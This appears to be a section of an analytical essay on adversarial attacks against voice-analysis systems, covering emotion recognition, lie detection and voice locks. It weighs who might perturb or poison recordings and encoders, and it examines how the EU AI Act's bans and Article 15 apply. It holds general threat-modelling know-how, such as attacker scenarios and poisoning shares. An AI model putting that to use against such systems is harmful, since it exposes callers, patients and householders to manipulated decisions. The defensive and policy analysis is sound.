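| Defence | Task | Attack in the test | Effect on clean speech | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Emotion | Single-step | Recall up 0.4–4.4 points | Unclear |
| Similarity-based adversarial training | Emotion | Single-step | Recall usually lower, by up to 18 points | Unclear |
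| Federated adversarial training | Emotion | Single-step, five-step and DeepFool | Recall up 1–2 points | Apparently, but with few steps |
| Random resizing | Emotion | Same three attacks | Recall down 1.3 points | No |
| Network design and augmentation | Emotion | Single-step and iterative | Not reported with augmentation | Apparently |
| Generative cleaning network | Emotion | Recorded background noise | Not reported | No |
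| Neural codecs | Transcription | Iterative | More errors with few codebooks | Yes, and it removed much of the benefit |
| Attack detector | Speaker identification | Eight white-box attacks | About 6% false alarms | No |

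## What harm could these attacks do?

Few of the tested defences have faced an attacker who adapts to them, so the harm depends mostly on who has a reason to attack, what they can access, and which decision follows from the system's output. Gong and Poellabauer are concerned about locks, lie detectors, diagnosis and polluted databases. Facchinetti and colleagues add an irritated customer classified as joyful, a virtual assistant that answers in the wrong tone, and an anxious job candidate classified as hostile. They describe what would go wrong in each case, but not who would alter the recording or what that person would gain.

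An adversarial example sounds much like the original to people, so the attack does less damage when somebody listens to the recording. A supervisor who plays a call labelled "happy" and hears a furious customer can correct the label. Listening helps less when people can't judge the answer by ear, as when they must decide whether a stranger's voice belongs to the account holder or whether slight hoarseness comes from a polyp. The risk is therefore greatest for decisions that software makes alone and that nobody can easily reverse.

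### Speakers who alter their own voice

In Gong and Poellabauer's example, a burglar enters a house by fooling a smart lock. The lock's microphone has to pick up a sound that makes his voice seem closer to the householder's, so he probably needs a recording of the householder or a way to query the system. The lock opens at once, and correcting the error later doesn't undo the burglary. Gong and Poellabauer point out that a verification system should rarely accept the wrong person and a lie detector should rarely miss a lie. A dishonest speaker would try to cause these errors.

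Speakers have easier access to the audio in a remote job interview or a telephone call made through an app, because they control the device that sends it. They can add a perturbation digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. But they seldom have the model and may never see the score, in which case they can't tell whether a practice attempt worked.

A patient might want to seem healthy to an insurer or ill to a benefits office, and a caller might exaggerate anger to reach a more experienced agent. The text of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 lists software that ranks emergency calls as a high-risk use. If such software used distress in the voice to rank calls, a caller who faked distress could push someone else down the queue.

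Some people only want to keep their mood private, and Testa and colleagues designed tones for doing this around smart speakers. Whether hiding a mood harms anyone depends on whether the company that makes the device had a right to know it.

### People who alter someone else's recording

A third party has to alter the audio before it reaches the model, which they could do by changing a stored file, tampering with calling software, or playing a sound in the same room. In Facchinetti and colleagues' police scenario, a system classes a suspect's true statements as lies. The attacker would need access to the interview recording and a reason to incriminate the suspect.

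An insider who can replace the recording may have simpler options, such as editing the score, deleting the file or changing the report. Altering the recording makes more sense when one organisation holds the audio and another runs the model. Suppose a company pays an outside call centre according to how satisfied its customers sound, and scores the calls with its own software. The call centre can't edit the scores, but it can alter the recordings before it sends them. An auditor who played a few calls would hear ordinary conversations, but might become suspicious after comparing them with the software's labels.

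The attacker is less obvious in the depression scenario. Facchinetti and colleagues imagine an attack that makes a depressed patient seem healthy, so the patient receives too little treatment. The patient might carry out the attack to avoid a diagnosis. A third party would need some other motive, such as saving the cost of treatment or wishing the patient harm. In their voice-disorder experiment, Perelli and colleagues tested only the opposite error, in which a healthy person seems ill.

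### Suppliers of poisoned data

Someone who supplies recordings, labels or a pretrained encoder can plant a trigger in the model without access to the finished system. The trigger can affect any decision the model later makes about a recording that contains it, and the supplier can use it personally or share it with others.

The amount of data an attacker needs to control depends on the attack. Fortier and colleagues poisoned about 6 percent of the clips in their emotion experiment. If a system learned equally from 10,000 users' devices and an attack on it needed the same share, the attacker would have to control about 600 devices. Publishing a poisoned encoder or dataset for others to download may be easier, but the attacker then can't choose who uses it.

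Gong and Poellabauer describe a different problem, in which adversarial examples pollute large collections of speech that researchers analyse with machine learning, such as recordings from voice-controlled devices. This could lead to false conclusions even if the model is sound, and so affect decisions that researchers, companies or health services base on the overall result.

If a result is a simple proportion, an attacker can shift it by at most the share of recordings they alter. Suppose a health service estimates how common depression is by running a classifier on 100,000 recordings. An attacker who alters 1,000 of them can change at most 1,000 labels, which moves the estimate by at most 1 percentage point. That makes little difference to an estimate of 20 percent but could halve an estimate of 2 percent. Estimates for small subgroups are more exposed, because the same number of altered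 recordings is a larger share of the subgroup.

### What depends on the output?

The call-centre scenario has the strongest basis in commercial use, since companies were selling emotion detection to call centres by 2013. Facchinetti and colleagues describe research by Petrushin and others on software that would use a caller's emotion to help rank voice messages and choose a suitable agent. One wrong label might make a caller wait longer or lose the company a customer. The harm would be greater if the company also used the labels to judge its staff.

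The same paper gives less reason to think that the clinical, police and job-interview scenarios describe current practice. Facchinetti and colleagues present their five scenarios as illustrations and name no clinic, police force or employer that acts on such a system's output. They do cite research on acoustic signs of depression and suicide risk, which could help therapists, and on monitoring drivers' mental states to prevent accidents. Gong and Poellabauer describe many applications as cloud-based and security-sensitive, which suggests that the stakes could be high, but this doesn't show how many organisations rely on them.

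Regulation also doesn't prove that anyone uses voice analysis. The AI Act covers "polygraphs or similar tools" for police and border authorities, but only where other law permits them, and the entry isn't specific to voice. It shows that legislators considered the use important enough to regulate. Judging the actual risk would require knowing which organisations use voice analysis, how much weight they give the score, and whether a person reviews it.

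The experiments on emotion recognition and voice disorders attacked research models, so they demonstrate weaknesses in those models but don't document real attacks. A real attack would be hard to recognise. An operator who stores only the score has nothing to examine later, and one who stores the recording may mistake the attack for an ordinary error. An absence of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

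The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs would help investigators trace a suspicious decision, but they would probably also need the audio to find a perturbation. Keeping more audio creates a privacy risk, especially when the recordings concern health.

### Acting, coaching and cloned voices

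People may not need a perturbation to deceive these systems. An angry caller who wants to seem calm can speak calmly, and a job candidate can practise sounding confident. Emotion recognisers should be particularly easy to fool, because many were trained on acted speech. If such a system works well, it will label a convincing performance of calm as "calm", whatever the speaker feels.

For identity, the cheap alternative is a cloned voice, provided the attacker can obtain a good sample of the victim's speech.

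The alternatives don't cover every case:

| Aim | Simpler method | When a perturbation could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Seem calm or confident | Acting or coaching | The speaker can't keep up the act, or wants people to hear the real emotion |
| Pass as another person | Cloned voice or replayed recording | The system detects synthetic or replayed speech but misses the perturbation |
| Seem ill | Imitating symptoms | The imitation wouldn't convince a listener |
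| Hide an illness | Rehearsing, or using an old recording | The symptom is outside the speaker's control and the test requires new speech |
| Change someone else's label | Editing the score or replacing the recording | The attacker can reach the audio but not the score, and someone may listen to it |

A perturbation makes the most sense for an attacker who needs software to classify a voice differently from how people hear it, because acting changes the voice for both. A caller who wants to sound polite to an agent but be classified as angry can't do that by shouting. Once an attack works, an attacker could also use software to alter thousands of calls with little extra effort, while coaching takes effort for every speaker.

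These advantages exist only if the attack works on the target system, which is far from certain when the attacker doesn't know the model or has to play the sound in a room. Acting is probably the better choice for a single speaker trying to influence an emotion score, but someone altering another person's calls doesn't have that option.

### Errors without an attacker

Ordinary mistakes may do more harm than attacks. Suppose a system mislabels a share $e$ of its recordings, an attacker alters a share $q$, and a share $s$ of the altered recordings that would have received the right label now receive a wrong one. If the attacker chooses recordings without regard to whether the system would have been right, then

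$$\frac{\text{ordinary errors}}{\text{errors added by attacks}}=\frac{e}{q\,s\,(1-e)}.$$

In tests by Mousavi and colleagues, current speech encoders recognised four emotions in IEMOCAP with about 70 percent accuracy, so the error rate $e$ is about 0.3. If an attacker alters one call in 1,000 and always succeeds, a call centre with 10,000 calls a day gets about 3,000 ordinary errors and seven more from the attack, a ratio of more than 400 to one. Accuracy could be lower on real calls than on these acted scenes.

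Lie detectors can also flag more truthful people than liars when most people tell the truth. If 50 of 1,000 interviewees lie, and a detector correctly judges 80 percent of liars and 80 percent of truthful people, it catches 40 liars but also flags 190 truthful people, so 83 percent of those it flags are innocent. These figures are hypothetical, and real detectors may be less accurate. The false accusations that Facchinetti and colleagues warn about can therefore happen without an attack.

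The harm an attack does depends on more than the number of errors, because attackers choose which errors occur. Seven deliberate errors that all benefit one contractor could matter more than many random ones that send callers to the wrong queue. But ordinary errors aren't necessarily random either. According to one of the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data can lead to discriminatory results (reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden). If a system repeatedly mistakes one group's normal speech for anger, members of that group are harmed every time they call.

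The objection is much weaker for systems that verify a speaker's identity. Chen and colleagues measured an equal error rate of about 1 percent for a widely used speaker encoder, so at the corresponding threshold about one stranger in 100 gets in by chance. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can get in almost every time. A voice lock can therefore need protection from attacks even if it is accurate in normal use. For an emotion recogniser, improving accuracy may prevent more harm than protecting it from attacks.

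A more basic dispute is whether anyone can reliably infer an emotion from its expression. One side argues that emotions tend to produce recognisable patterns in the face and voice. The other argues that people express the same feeling in different ways, and that someone may raise their voice because they are angry, excited or on a bad phone line. Acted recordings can't resolve this because their labels don't show what the speakers felt.

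The harm depends largely on what the operator claims. A call centre may only need to know that a caller *sounds* angry, and a panel of listeners can check whether the system gets that right. An employer who concludes that a person *is* hostile, or a police officer who concludes that a suspect is lying, needs a reliable connection between how someone sounds and their state of mind. Without that connection, defending the system against perturbations doesn't make its answers valid. It may only make them more consistent, and a certificate of robustness could lead people to trust them more.

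Attacks can do harm even when a system doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, because someone may still act on its output. If an employer rejects every applicant with a high "hostility" score, a person who can manipulate the score controls who gets rejected. If the score doesn't measure hostility, the best remedy is for the employer to stop using it.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education. Article 5 of the text published by the Council of the European Union allows exceptions for medical or safety reasons, and a recital reproduced by DATUREX gives systems for therapeutic use as an example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains the ban by the imbalance of power that puts workers and students in a vulnerable position.

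The ban probably covers inferring emotions in job interviews. Article 5 mentions the workplace rather than recruitment, but the recital refers to "situations related to the workplace", and candidates have little power to refuse. In a call centre, software that infers an employee's emotions falls within the ban unless an exception applies. The argument about power applies less clearly to customers, so software that infers only their emotions is more likely to count as high-risk than as prohibited.

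The definition of emotion also matters. Another recital, again as reproduced by DATUREX, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the detection of a raised voice or whispering, unless that is used to infer an emotion. A product that reports "the caller is shouting" could therefore be treated differently from one that reports "the caller is angry", even if both respond to loudness. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban seems not to cover inferring intentions, so an employer might be able to argue that a lie detector is not an emotion recogniser.

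Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, sexual orientation or sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, or union membership. This would cover attempts to infer these traits from a voice. The ban does not list sex or age, the traits that researchers have targeted in their attacks.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over prohibited practices. That doesn't show that companies comply, because many authorities share responsibility for enforcement.

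### What Article 15 requires

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, any emotion recognition that the EU AI Act doesn't ban is high-risk. Article 6 makes exceptions for some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never for systems that profile people. A supplier of call-routing software would therefore struggle to use the exception if the software builds a profile of each caller.

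Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article names adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components, so it covers both a call with perturbed audio and a backdoor in a downloaded encoder.

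Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. It calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Unless a standard or an assessor requires adaptive attacks, a supplier could leave them out and report good results against the fast gradient sign method. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

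It is also unclear how the article applies to speakers who alter their own voice. A caller is neither the supplier nor the operator, so one who adds a perturbation could count as an unauthorised third party. Acting calm also changes the output, but is harder to describe as exploiting a vulnerability. If the article covers callers, it may oblige suppliers to make their systems resist tools that people use to keep their emotions private.

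The European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The table gives the current dates.

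| Use of voice analysis | Status under the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions elsewhere | High-risk, with limited exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| Lie detection for police or border authorities | High-risk where other law permits it | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking emergency calls | High-risk, with limited exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
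| Diagnosis by a medical device that needs third-party assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

These duties may not apply to voice locks. The amending regulation's list of biometric systems contains remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, but has no separate entry for systems that check a claimed identity, as voice locks do. Article 15 would then not cover one of the clearest targets for an attacker, although other security laws may apply.

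Many older systems will also remain exempt, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Suppliers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But an emotion recogniser that reached the market in November 2027 could stay in use at a private call centre without meeting Article 15, and the discovery of a new attack on it would not by itself change that.
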